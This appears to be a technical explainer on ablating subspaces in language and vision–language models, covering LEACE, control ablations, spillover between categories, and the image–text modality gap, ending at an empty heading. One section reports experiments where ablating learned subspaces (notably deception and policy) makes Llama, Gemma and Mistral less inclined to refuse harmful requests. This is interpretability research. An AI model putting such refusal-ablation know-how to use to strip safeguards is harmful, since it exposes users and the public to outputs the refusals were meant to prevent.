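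Two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions have an expected overlap of k/d. This is because a random direction of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1. Each square is therefore 1/d on average, and the k components within a given subspace contribute k/d. For k = 2 and d = 4,096, this is about 0.0005. Sharma and colleagues generated random subspaces for three language models, and the overlaps matched the formula.

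Unrelated categories can easily exceed that baseline, because activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If nearly all the variation lay within 100 dimensions, two unrelated planes drawn from those dimensions would overlap by about 0.02, or 40 times the nominal chance level. An overlap above k/d therefore does not show that two categories are related.

Overlap is also the same in both directions and ignores the readout, so it cannot fully predict damage. Sharma and colleagues found that overlap and the size of the effect on other categories had a rank correlation of 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlations may be weak partly because they measured overlap after removing a component tied to the decision to refuse, but ablated the original subspaces.

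They suggest that the missing factor is how closely the removed subspace aligns with directions that correlate with the model's decision. This corresponds to the readout in the formula above, but their evidence is mixed. Their main analysis associates closer alignment with larger effects, while an appendix reports the opposite for several models. In Gemma, the subspace for deceptive requests was at least 75 degrees from the decision directions, yet removing it had some of the largest effects. Directions that correlate with a decision may not approximate the readout well.

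### Keeping the mean and editing the weights

The basic projection sets the component in the subspace to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. If a component usually lies between 4 and 6, zero is an extreme value. Researchers can instead set it to its average μ:

h′ = h − αBBᵀ(h − μ)

The margin then falls by α wᵀBBᵀ(h − μ), so only the difference from the average matters. In the three-axis example, h_A and h_B average 1.5 along the first axis. Setting both components to 1.5 raises A's margin by 0.3 and lowers B's by 0.4, whereas setting them to zero lowered A's by 0.6 and B's by 1.6.

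A researcher can also edit the model's weights instead of its activations. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current VLMs, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Multiplying the initial embeddings, every matrix that produces such an output, and any constant terms by I − BBᵀ keeps all activations out of the subspace. This gives the same result as projecting the activations after every addition, but needs no extra computation when the model runs.

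Editing only the readout has the same effect as ablating the activation just before it, because wᵀ(I − BBᵀ)h is the same number whether the projection acts on w or on h. In a dual encoder, projecting a subspace out of the image vectors, the text vectors or both therefore gives the same scores. The scores can differ if the model rescales the vectors to length 1 afterwards, because each text vector may need a different scaling factor.

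### LEACE and oblique projections

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all linearly readable information about a concept. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Many projections make these means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared change.

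It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean and rescale the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Find the part that lies in the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Convert this part back to the original scale.
4. Subtract it from the original activation.

For a yes-or-no category with difference of means v and covariance matrix Σ, these steps reduce to

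h′ = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

Orthogonal projection and LEACE both move an activation along the difference-of-means direction v, but by different amounts. Orthogonal projection subtracts the activation's component along v, while LEACE subtracts a multiple of v set by the output of a linear probe with direction Σ⁻¹v. After LEACE, the activations lie in a plane that is usually not perpendicular to v, so the projection is usually oblique. LEACE therefore lowers a category's margin by the product of its readout's weight on v and the scaled probe output for its activation.

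Belrose and colleagues give an example with two units. The label is +1 or −1, the first unit is +1 or −1 at random, and the second unit is the sum of the two. The orthogonal projection sets the second unit to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with the value of the first unit, with a mean squared change of 1. Both remove all information about the label, but LEACE preserves the part of the second unit that the first unit can predict.

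LEACE makes the smallest possible change, but that change can still be drastic. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept is a vector with as many independent components as the embedding. LEACE then reduces every centred embedding to zero, even though some of the relevant covariances are small.

The type of projection matters for ablation experiments because the later layers stay fixed. A projection is defined by the directions it deletes and the space in which the remaining activations lie. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that only the deleted directions affect the predictions of a new linear readout trained after the ablation without a penalty on large weights. If researchers keep the old readout, the choice of space usually matters too. The paper's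 method, SPLICE, chooses the space so that the covariance between the activations and a second label stays exactly the same.

The same idea applies to the three-axis example. Because h_A and h_B are not parallel, an oblique projection can map h_A to zero and leave h_B unchanged. B then loses nothing, whereas it loses 0.32 under the orthogonal projection. The 0.32 loss comes from both the choice of projection and the overlap between the two directions.

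*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even LEACE can have very unequal effects within one task. One of the paper's tasks is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays after erasing information about whether the patient has a chest tube. In its data, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE makes the average score equal in the two groups, so it lowers the scores of images with a tube relative to the others.

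If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the probability of ranking a collapsed lung with a tube above a healthy lung without one is

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

Here β is the difference between the two rates, 0.77, and Δ is the distance between the average scores of collapsed and healthy lungs within each group, in standard deviations. For a collapsed lung without a tube and a healthy lung with one, 1 − β becomes 1 + β. With Δ = 2, both probabilities would be 92% without the shift, but LEACE lowers the first to 63% and raises the second to 99%. He and colleagues tested the prediction on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using CLIP, SigLIP and two other image encoders, and report that the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

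### Where the linear account breaks down

The first complication is normalisation. Many models rescale activations before each layer, and a dual encoder usually scales its final vectors to length 1. In the three-axis example, removing the first axis shortens h_A from 2.24 to 2 and h_B from 2.24 to 1. If the model then restores the original length, A's margin is 1.79 instead of 1.6, and B's is 1.34 instead of 0.6. Rescaling undoes part of the damage, and it raises the margin more for the category that lost more energy.

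In CLIP, rescaling an image vector multiplies every class score by the same positive number. This cannot change which class the model picks for that image, but it can change which of several images best matches a caption. In a generative model, the rescaled activation passes through more nonlinear layers, so the effects are harder to predict.

Those layers have no fixed w. The closest equivalent is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation. This gradient varies between inputs and accurately predicts the effect of only small changes to the activation. A full ablation can move the activation to a region where the gradient is quite different.

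Varying α tests how serious this is, because the linear formula predicts damage proportional to α. Sharma and colleagues varied α while removing the subspace for deceptive requests from two language models. In Llama-3-8B, the effect was close to proportional: removing half the component changed the target category's margin by 1.02, compared with 2.20 for full removal. In Gemma-2-9B, the changes were 0.76 and 3.26, and extrapolating from the effect at α = 0.1 would predict a change of only 0.9 for full removal. The linear formula still worked when they removed only the private directions in Gemma's subspace, where the changes were 0.57 and 1.14. Zhang and colleagues also report that α had an abrupt effect instead of a gradual one in one multimodal model, Liquid.

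Removing the same subspace again at a later layer takes away only what the intervening layers have added to it, because projecting twice off a subspace has the same effect as projecting once. If those layers add little, the second removal has little effect. In the multimodal model Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues removed one direction and compared the change in accuracy on a spatial task with that on a logic task. The two changes differed by 33.2 percentage points when they removed the direction at one layer and by 32.0 when they removed it at eight.

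If later layers do rebuild the information, subspaces learned from the intact model may miss part of the concept, because each ablation changes the activations in the layers after it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE one layer at a time, learning each projection from activations already altered by the earlier ones. They used this procedure to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The intact LLaMA-7B model had a loss of 0.69, which did not change when they removed random subspaces of the same rank. LEACE raised the loss to 1.73 and an orthogonal projection raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts tokens from their frequency alone.

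They conclude that using only the orthogonal projection would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. But that projection also set the removed components to zero, whereas LEACE preserved their mean, so the oblique angle does not account for the whole difference.

The removal method can also change which layer seems most important. In BERT, an older language model, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of probing deleted 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11.

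LEACE can cause problems when applied repeatedly because its oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen activations. In early experiments, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance of the activations. The mixture still removes all linearly readable information about the concept, but it changes the activations more than LEACE alone.

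## Telling a shared direction from other causes of spillover

If removing category A's subspace lowers performance on category B, the two categories may share a direction. Four other causes can produce the same drop, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Common answer direction | Counting and spatial questions both end in "yes" or "no" | Remove the direction that separates the answers, then compare what remains of the two subspaces |
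| Generic damage | Removing this much of any activation would disrupt the later layers | Remove random directions with the same rank and energy |
| Prerequisite skill | Questions about a chart require reading its labels | Type the labels into the question |
| Changed answer format | The model writes "three bicycles" where the scoring program expects "3" | Score content and format separately |

### Random directions as a control

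Because of superposition, removing any subspace destroys some information. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore compare the ablated model with one that has had a random subspace removed, not just with the intact model.

Giving a random control the same rank and layers as the learned subspace does not match the energy (squared length) removed. In a model with d dimensions, a random rank-k subspace contains k/d of an activation's energy on average, which is 0.04% for a rank-2 subspace in 5,120 dimensions. Learned directions usually contain far more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction learned from annotated scores carried between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance in five sets of text representations, while random directions averaged between 0.05%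 and 0.26%. A random control may therefore do no damage only because it removes almost nothing.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges this weakness in its control. It also uses only one random subspace, so it does not show how much the damage varies between draws.

One way to match the energy is to subtract a vector of the right length in a random direction r:

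h′ = h − ‖BBᵀh‖ r

This control matches the size of the ablation's change at every token, but it adds a new component instead of removing an existing one, because r is nearly perpendicular to h. If h has a squared length of 100 and the ablation removes a component with a squared length of 4, the ablation lowers the activation's squared length to 96, while the control raises it to about 104.

Another way is to project off directions along which the activations vary a lot. This can match the energy and also shortens the activation, but such directions probably carry information that the model uses. This control is therefore stricter, and it can give very different results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) learned subspaces that distinguish eleven languages in four language models, then tested classifiers that identified the language perfectly from intact activations.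 In Qwen2.5-7B, removing ten language directions cut the classifier's accuracy to 36%, while removing ten random directions left it at 100%. But removing the ten leading principal components, learned without language labels, also cut accuracy to 36%, so the random control alone would have made the language subspace look special.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole blocks of a vision model. One of its controls keeps the magnitude of the change in each channel but flips signs, which destroys the relation between the change and what the block computed. Another useful control is to remove a subspace learned from shuffled labels, which tests whether the learning procedure tends to find directions whose removal causes damage.

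### Subspaces that carry other features

Even if removing a learned subspace does more damage than every control, the subspace may carry features unrelated to the category. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains.

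The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and the counts lay along a twisting curve in this six-dimensional subspace. When they removed the leading components at one early layer, the model's prediction error rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They used random subspaces of the same dimension as a control.

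Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace spanned by certain features is not necessarily dedicated to them, since many other features may be in superposition with them. They consider their own experiment safer because the counting subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for superposition. This reasoning applies less to a text-reading subspace in a VLM, because many images contain no text.

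They also replaced the count instead of deleting it. At the end of a 42-character line, they replaced the activation with the average for other counts, and changing only the six-dimensional component was enough to alter the model's decision to break the line. A similar replacement could help explain spillover in a VLM. Suppose a researcher replaces the component for "left" with the one for "right". If the answers to left-right questions and navigation questions both change accordingly, both tasks use the position information. General damage would make the answers worse but wouldn't consistently reverse them.

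### Prerequisites and changed answers

Some tasks depend on the results of others. A model can't compare two bars in a chart if it can't read which countries they represent, so removing a text-reading subspace lowers accuracy on charts even if the comparison uses other directions. If typing the labels into the question restores accuracy, the ablation removed an input to the comparison. If accuracy stays low, the comparison may use the removed directions. The test assumes the ablated model can still read typed text.

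When one skill is a prerequisite for another, removing their subspaces often causes asymmetric damage. If chart comparison depends on text reading, for instance, removing the chart-comparison subspace might leave text reading intact, even though removing the text-reading subspace impairs chart comparison. But asymmetry alone does not establish that one skill is a prerequisite for the other, because unequal readout weights on a shared direction also produce it.

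An ablation can also change the form of a model's answer without changing its ability to solve the problem. Punglia and colleagues found a case where this made the model look better. They were testing an earlier proposal that language-specific components in the middle layers interfere with reasoning. They partly projected out a language subspace in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, amplified it in the later layers, and tested the model on 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages.

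| Intervention | Correct answers | Answers in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Rank 10, half the standard strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Rank 1, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The rank-10 intervention gave the most correct answers of the 37 the researchers tried. However, about a fifth of its answers were in the wrong language, and the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell by almost nine percentage points. The rank-1 intervention raised this share by 1.6 points. The researchers chose that intervention and measured its benefit on the same problems, so the small gain needs confirmation on new ones.

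They then reproduced the pattern without editing any activations. They left each problem in its original language but wrote the worked examples and the request for an answer in English or Chinese. In nine other languages, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points with English prompts and 3.4 points with Chinese ones, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. A change in output language is therefore enough to produce gains of this size.

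The switch can be avoided. In another model, GLM-Z1, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6% when the English examples were combined with an explicit request to answer in the problem's language. The share of answers in the right language also rose, from 94.5% to 97.0%.

Removing a text-reading subspace from a VLM might make the model answer a multiple-choice question with a sentence instead of a letter. A strict scoring program would record this as a loss of counting or spatial ability. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers avoids this error but does not measure what the model would write.

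### A common answer direction

Sharma and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether subspaces overlap because their categories share an answer. They studied six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test categories were five kinds of request that a model should refuse. Each prompt asked for the word REFUSE or COMPLY, and they defined the margin as the log-probability of REFUSE minus that of COMPLY.

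All five subspaces could overlap simply because each contains a direction that separates these two answers. The researchers therefore removed this decision component before measuring overlap:

1. Pool the differences between matched activations from all categories and compute their principal components.
2. Rank the components by how strongly they correlate with the margin, ignoring the sign.
3. Project the top two off each category's differences.
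4. Use the two leading principal components of what remains as the category's subspace.

The table gives their results for the three smaller models, averaged over the last 12 layers. The changes are absolute values in log-probability units.

| Model | Overlap before removing the decision component | Overlap after | Change in the category's own margin | Change in other categories' margins | Change for random subspaces |
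|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The paper argues that the decision component inflates overlap, but in the table this holds only for Llama. In Gemma and Mistral, overlap rose slightly after the removal. This can happen because other components, which may be more alike across categories, take the place of those removed.

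Removing random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than removing the learned ones, so the damage is not simply the result of removing two directions. The researchers matched the random subspaces to the learned ones in rank and layer but not in energy, so the ratios probably overstate how special the learned directions are.

The effects on other categories were almost as large as those on the category itself. The full results for Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output, show how the effects were distributed. Negative numbers mean the model became less inclined to refuse.

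| Subspace removed | Harm | Copyright | Deception | Sexual content | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deception | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The effects are strongly asymmetric. Removing the policy subspace lowered the margin for harm by 6.71, while removing the harm subspace lowered the margin for policy by 0.21. Sharma and colleagues describe policy and similar categories as upstream control points, meaning that removing them affects many other categories.

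The five numbers in each row are nearly equal, so a simpler explanation is that each ablation shifted a general tendency to refuse. If two categories shared a direction that the others lacked, the entries for that pair would be unusually large. But the choice of subspace accounts for about 99% of the variance among these 25 numbers, and effects specific to a pair of categories account for less than 1%. In Llama-3-8B, the choice of subspace accounts for about 31%, the category tested for 60% and specific pairs for 8%. This pattern fits a common answer direction better than a set of directions shared by particular pairs.

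The experiment can't rule out that explanation, because the subspaces that the researchers ablated still contained the decision component.

Removing the harm subspace had little effect on other categories, but this may be because the subspace missed most of what the model uses to identify harmful requests. Removing it changed harm's own margin by only 0.47 in Gemma and 0.15 in Mistral, while removing the policy subspace changed policy's margin by 16.2.

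### Why overlap predicts damage poorly

The overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it cannot predict damage that depends on which one is removed. In Gemma-2-9B, deception and sexual content had the highest overlap of any pair, 0.69. Removing the deception subspace lowered the margin for sexual content by 7.55, while removing the sexual-content subspace raised the margin for deception by 1.03.

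Sharma and colleagues found similar mismatches in a second experiment, which used topics as the categories and tested how readily models agree with a user's false statements. In Gemma-2-9B, mathematics and science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the mathematics subspace lowered the model's margin for agreeing on science questions by 3.15, but removing the science subspace raised the margin on mathematics questions by 0.25.

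The correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was no stronger in the larger models than in the smaller ones. It was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while the trend in Mistral-Small-24B was qualitatively different.

The correlation between overlap and damage also depended on how many decision components the researchers removed before measuring overlap. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.54 after they removed one component, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four, while the average overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.68. Overlap may have predicted damage mainly when it still reflected the common answer direction.

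### Splitting shared from private directions

Sharma and colleagues also tried to test the shared part of two subspaces separately from the rest. They started with rank-2 subspaces from which they had removed the decision component, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find the principal angles between the subspaces. Each angle comes with a pair of directions, p in A's subspace and q in B's.
2. Call a pair shared if its cosine is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of at most 60 degrees.
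3. For each shared pair, take the direction halfway between p and q. These halfway directions span the shared subspace.
4. Project the shared subspace off A's original directions and rescale what is left to length 1. This gives A's private directions. Do the same for B.
5. Remove the shared subspace, A's private directions and B's private directions in separate runs, and measure the margin on new prompts.

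If the split works, removing the shared subspace should affect both categories, and removing private directions should affect mainly one. The paper reports a pattern of this kind for some pairs, but the fourth step has a flaw. Suppose p and q are θ degrees apart, s is the direction halfway between them, and t is perpendicular to s in the same plane. Then

p = cos(θ/2) s + sin(θ/2) t

q = cos(θ/2) s − sin(θ/2) t

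Removing s leaves a multiple of t in both cases, and rescaling gives t for A and −t for B. These lie on the same line, so projecting out either one gives the same result. When both pairs of directions count as shared, the two private subspaces are therefore identical, and neither is private to its category.

The published numbers fit this. For deception and sexual content in Gemma-2-9B, where both pairs counted as shared, removing deception's private directions gave changes of −1.14 and −1.13, and removing sexual content's gave −1.13 and −1.12. For deception and harm in Llama-3-8B, removing deception's private directions gave +1.68 and +2.30, and removing harm's gave +1.67 and +2.27. The small differences are probably due to rounding in the computation. Sharma and colleagues caution that their method removes shared components and does not uniquely decompose the two subspaces.

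For deception and sexual content in Llama-3-8B, only one pair counted as shared, so the private subspaces could differ. Removing the shared direction raised the two margins by 0.88 and 0.91. Removing deception's private directions raised them by 0.29 and 0.28, and removing those of sexual content raised them by 2.67 and 2.64. The caption is unclear about what the two numbers in each result are, but a separate test in the paper suggests that they are the changes for the two categories. If so, removing the private directions of sexual content affected both categories almost equally, and about three times as much as removing the shared direction did.

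Deception and harm in Gemma are another counterexample. Their overlap was only 0.09, so no pair of directions could have a cosine above about 0.44, and none met the paper's criterion for a shared direction. Yet removing the directions left for deception caused spillover, with changes of −4.38 and −4.09, possibly because those directions still affected the choice between REFUSE and COMPLY.

A better test would count a direction as private to A only if it lies in A's subspace and is perpendicular to every direction in B's. It would also use categories with different answers, so that a general shift toward one answer would not be mistaken for a shared representation. Counting and text reading in a VLM meet this second condition more easily than five categories that all share the same two answer words.

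The study has other limits for questions about VLMs. Its prompts contain only text, the links it finds between overlap and damage are correlations, and its margins compare two fixed words rather than the answers the models would write freely.

### Two languages and one answer subspace

The bilingual experiment in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* gives clearer evidence of sharing, because the researchers trained small models whose tasks they controlled completely. Each model learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, in two artificial languages that had no symbols in common but passed through the same network. The researchers analysed 20 models, all of which solved at least 98% of new problems in both languages.

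For each language, the researchers averaged the activations for each of the 113 possible answers and kept the eight directions along which these averages differed most. They then removed the subspace spanned by one language's eight directions while testing the other language. The projection kept the tested language's mean activation, so the damage did not come from setting the component in that subspace to zero.

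| Subspace removed at the final layer | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The tested language's own | 99.2 |
| The other language's | 98.9 |
| The same language's, from a separately trained model | 0.1 |
| Random | 0.1 |

Removing a subspace learned from one language damaged performance in the other almost as much as removing the other language's own subspace. The separately trained model is a control for the possibility that removing any subspace learned from addition would do the same damage.

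That control is less strict than it seems. Separately trained networks can store the same information in unrelated directions. The average cosine of the angles between their answer subspaces was 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces, so removing the foreign subspace probably removed little more energy than removing a random one. The experiment shows that the damage is specific to this model's directions, but it lacks a control that removes the same amount of energy.

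The controls did matter in a variant where the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers. Removing the other language's subspace at the final layer lowered performance by 97.9 points, but removing the foreign and random subspaces also lowered it by averages of 22.9 and 23.4 points. Without these controls, a researcher would have attributed the whole 97.9-point loss to sharing.

The languages shared a subspace but represented each number differently. In the models that learned only addition, the average activations for the same answer in the two languages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.015, so the two languages had different directions for "seven". When the researchers used one language's output symbols to read answers computed in the other, accuracy was 1.1%, barely above the chance level of 0.9%. In the variant with the larger-number task, the cosine rose to 0.843, but removing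 the other language's subspace did almost the same damage as in the addition-only models.

An ablation can show that two tasks depend on the same subspace, but not that the model encodes information for both in the same way. If removing a counting subspace also destroyed a VLM's ability to compare sizes, the model might still use different codes within that subspace for the two tasks. Researchers could test this within the subspace by swapping activation components between the tasks, or by applying a classifier trained on one task's activations to the other's.

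### When removal causes no loss

B may use a subspace even if removing it leaves B's performance unchanged, because B may have the same information elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, removing subspace A lowers B's accuracy by 2 points, removing subspace C lowers it by 1 point, and removing both lowers it by 40. Either subspace alone is nearly sufficient, so each looks unimportant when only that one is removed.

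*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a systematic test for language models. It first removes the main circuit for a task, the components that contribute most to performance in the intact model. It then looks for components that had little effect before the removal but matter after it. The same approach could work for subspaces, by removing A's subspace, relearning directions for B from the altered activations, and removing those as well.

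After Punglia and colleagues removed their language subspaces, newly trained classifiers still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy, even when the researchers removed 100 directions. Some of the surviving information might serve as a backup that helps the model choose its output language, but the classifiers do not show whether the model uses it.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Some compensation might occur after any disturbance of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tested this in a vision model by ablating blocks in pairs and groups and comparing the results with size-matched controls. It found that compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the disturbance.

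What looks like compensation may already have been at work in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that later components often act as counterweights to a signal. In their account, the response of a later component r is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is the signed strength of the signal, own_r is the component's independent contribution and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, the component opposes the signal. For example, suppose a signal adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's response, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 5. It looks as if another component had stepped in to restore 2, although none changed how it works.

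Removing the later component while the main signal is intact can help distinguish a counterweight from an unused backup. In the example, removing the counterweight raises the margin from 3 to 5, whereas removing an unused backup would leave the margin unchanged. Varying the strength of the ablation provides a further check. A component with a fixed slope would respond in proportion to the change in the signal, while the response of a backup that starts working only after severe damage would bend suddenly.

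Removing a subspace at every later layer prevents the model from rebuilding the information within that subspace. The model may still carry that information in other directions, so a researcher who finds no spillover also needs to run the joint ablation before concluding that two categories are separate.

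## Directions shared by images and text

Researchers can also run the removal experiment on modalities. They look for directions that a model uses for images, for text or for both, remove them, and measure what the model loses. In a dual encoder such as CLIP, image and text embeddings stay apart even though training pulls each image and its caption together. Researchers disagree about which directions connect the two kinds of embedding.

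### The modality gap

A trained dual encoder places image and text embeddings in separate regions of the joint space, a separation called the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in six dual encoders whose embeddings all have length 1. In the smallest CLIP model, the average image and text embeddings were 0.72 apart on LAION, a collection of captioned web images. In SigLIP2, they were 1.08 apart. Proposed causes include networks' tendency to place their outputs in narrow cones, the contrastive loss, and training captions that don't fit their images.

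CLIP can match photographs with captions despite the gap, because it only has to rank the captions against one another. Suppose a photograph's embedding is v = ω + γ, where ω is specific to images and γ is the content. For two captions y₁ and y₂, the difference in score is

v·(y₁ − y₂) = γ·(y₁ − y₂) + ω·(y₁ − y₂)

If ω has the same dot product with every caption, the last term is zero and the gap has no effect on the ranking. If the content term is 0.05 higher for the right caption but the modality term is 0.08 higher for the wrong one, the model picks the wrong one. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that removing ω reverses the order of two captions exactly when the modality term has the opposite sign to the content term and is larger in magnitude.

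Their proof covers removing ω only from the photograph. If researchers also remove the text-specific part of each caption and then rescale the captions to length 1, the captions that lost the most are scaled up the most, which can change the order of the captions.

Image and text embeddings differ in shape as well as in position. Subtracting each modality's average from its embeddings makes the averages equal, and in CLIP a linear classifier can then no longer separate images from text. But a test based on each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image still identified the captions with 99% accuracy.

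### Active for one modality, yet pointing the same way

A sparse dictionary makes it possible to study the gap feature by feature. Researchers train one sparse autoencoder on both kinds of embedding, then give each feature a modality score:

a_image / (a_image + a_text)

Here a is the feature's average strength on images or on text. A feature with a score near 1 is active only for images, one with a score near 0 is active only for text, and one with a score around one half is active for both.

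Papadimitriou and colleagues computed these scores for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. Most features scored close to 0 or 1. When they weighted the features by strength, almost all of the weight fell on single-modality features. The training mix doesn't fully explain this, because changing it from five images per text to five texts per image altered how many features of each kind appeared but left the strongest features much the same.

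A photograph can resemble its caption even if nearly every important feature is active for only one modality, because a feature's activity and its direction are separate properties. The researchers used each feature's direction as a classifier to tell images from text. A direction perpendicular to the difference between the modalities would classify correctly 50% of the time, and many features came close to that, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though they were active for only one modality.

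A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The first axis encodes modality, with every photograph at 1 and every caption at −1. The second axis is 1 if the photograph or caption includes a surfboard and 0 otherwise. Feature A points along (0.2, 0.98) and feature B along (−0.2, 0.98), and each is active only when an embedding's component along it exceeds 1.

| Input | Embedding | Component along A | Component along B | Active feature |
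|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a surfboard | (1, 1) | 1.18 | 0.78 | A |
| Caption with a surfboard | (−1, 1) | 0.78 | 1.18 | B |
| Photograph without one | (1, 0) | 0.20 | −0.20 | None |
| Caption without one | (−1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.20 | None |

A is an image-only feature and B is a text-only feature, but each lies 78 degrees from the modality axis and their cosine similarity is 0.92. A sparse autoencoder applies a threshold by keeping only the strongest features for each input and setting the rest to zero. Each feature's small tilt towards one modality determines which inputs raise it above that threshold.

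To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score. For features i and j, it is

E[zᵢ z′ⱼ] × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in an image, z′ⱼ is the strength of feature j in the matching caption, E is the average over matching pairs, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. The score is high when two features are active for the same pairs and point the same way. One image feature for surfboards, for example, had links to a whole cluster of text features for related descriptions.

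The bridge scores of all pairs of features add up to the average dot product between reconstructed images and their reconstructed captions. However, a pair can have a high score without helping the model match images to captions. For example, two features that are active for every photograph and every caption would have a high score, but they would raise an image's similarity to right and wrong captions alike. Finding out which pairs of features the model needs for matching requires a removal experiment.

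### Equal energy and the choice of dictionary

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that features active for both modalities account for the alignment, and that the single-modality bridges are a product of the dictionary. The surfboard example shows how the same embeddings can fit both descriptions. One dictionary contains A, B, an image offset (1, 0) and a text offset (−1, 0). In this dictionary, the surfboard photograph is 1.02 times A plus 0.80 times the image offset, and the caption is 1.02 times B plus 0.80 times the text offset. Another dictionary replaces A and B with a single surfboard direction, (0, 1). The photograph is then this direction plus the image offset, and the caption is this direction plus the text offset. Both dictionaries are exact and use two features per embedding, so we can't choose between them based on accuracy or sparsity.

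The researchers choose between the single surfboard direction and the pair A and B by assuming that a concept common to both modalities has the same energy in images as in text. A feature's energy is the average of its squared strength. The single direction meets this condition if surfboards are equally common in photographs and captions. A and B don't, because all of A's energy comes from photographs and all of B's from captions.

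Training includes a small penalty that is lower when a photograph and its caption have similar feature strengths. This is a stricter condition than equal energy. A feature that responded to red objects in photographs and to unrelated words in captions could have equal energy in both, but it would rarely be active for both a photograph and its own caption. The penalty's weight needs careful tuning. Below about 0.0001, the penalty had almost no effect, and above 0.001, it produced features that were active for every input.

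The assumption is questionable for concepts that people photograph more often than they mention. If 60% of photographs show the sky but only 5% of captions mention it, a "sky" feature that is equally strong in both has 12 times as much energy in images. It would still be classed after training as bimodal, or active for both modalities, because 92% of its energy comes from images and the range for bimodal features is 5% to 95%. The researchers report that most features have shares near 0, one half or 1, so the exact cut-off makes little difference.

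They first tested the penalty on artificial embeddings with known features. When the true features had equal energy, the ordinary autoencoder recovered activation patterns with an average similarity of 0.29 to the true ones. The penalty raised this to 0.52, which is still only a partial recovery. When the features did not have equal energy, the average similarity was 0.83 without the penalty and 0.81 with it, so the penalty did not create false bimodal features.

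In the six real models, the penalty barely changed reconstruction quality but shifted the bridge scores towards bimodal features. For each model, the researchers divided the total score of pairs with at least one bimodal feature by the total for pairs with none. They report that this ratio increased more than tenfold across models, but it did so only in the smallest CLIP model, where it rose from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other five, the increase was between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold.

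### Removing the single-modality features

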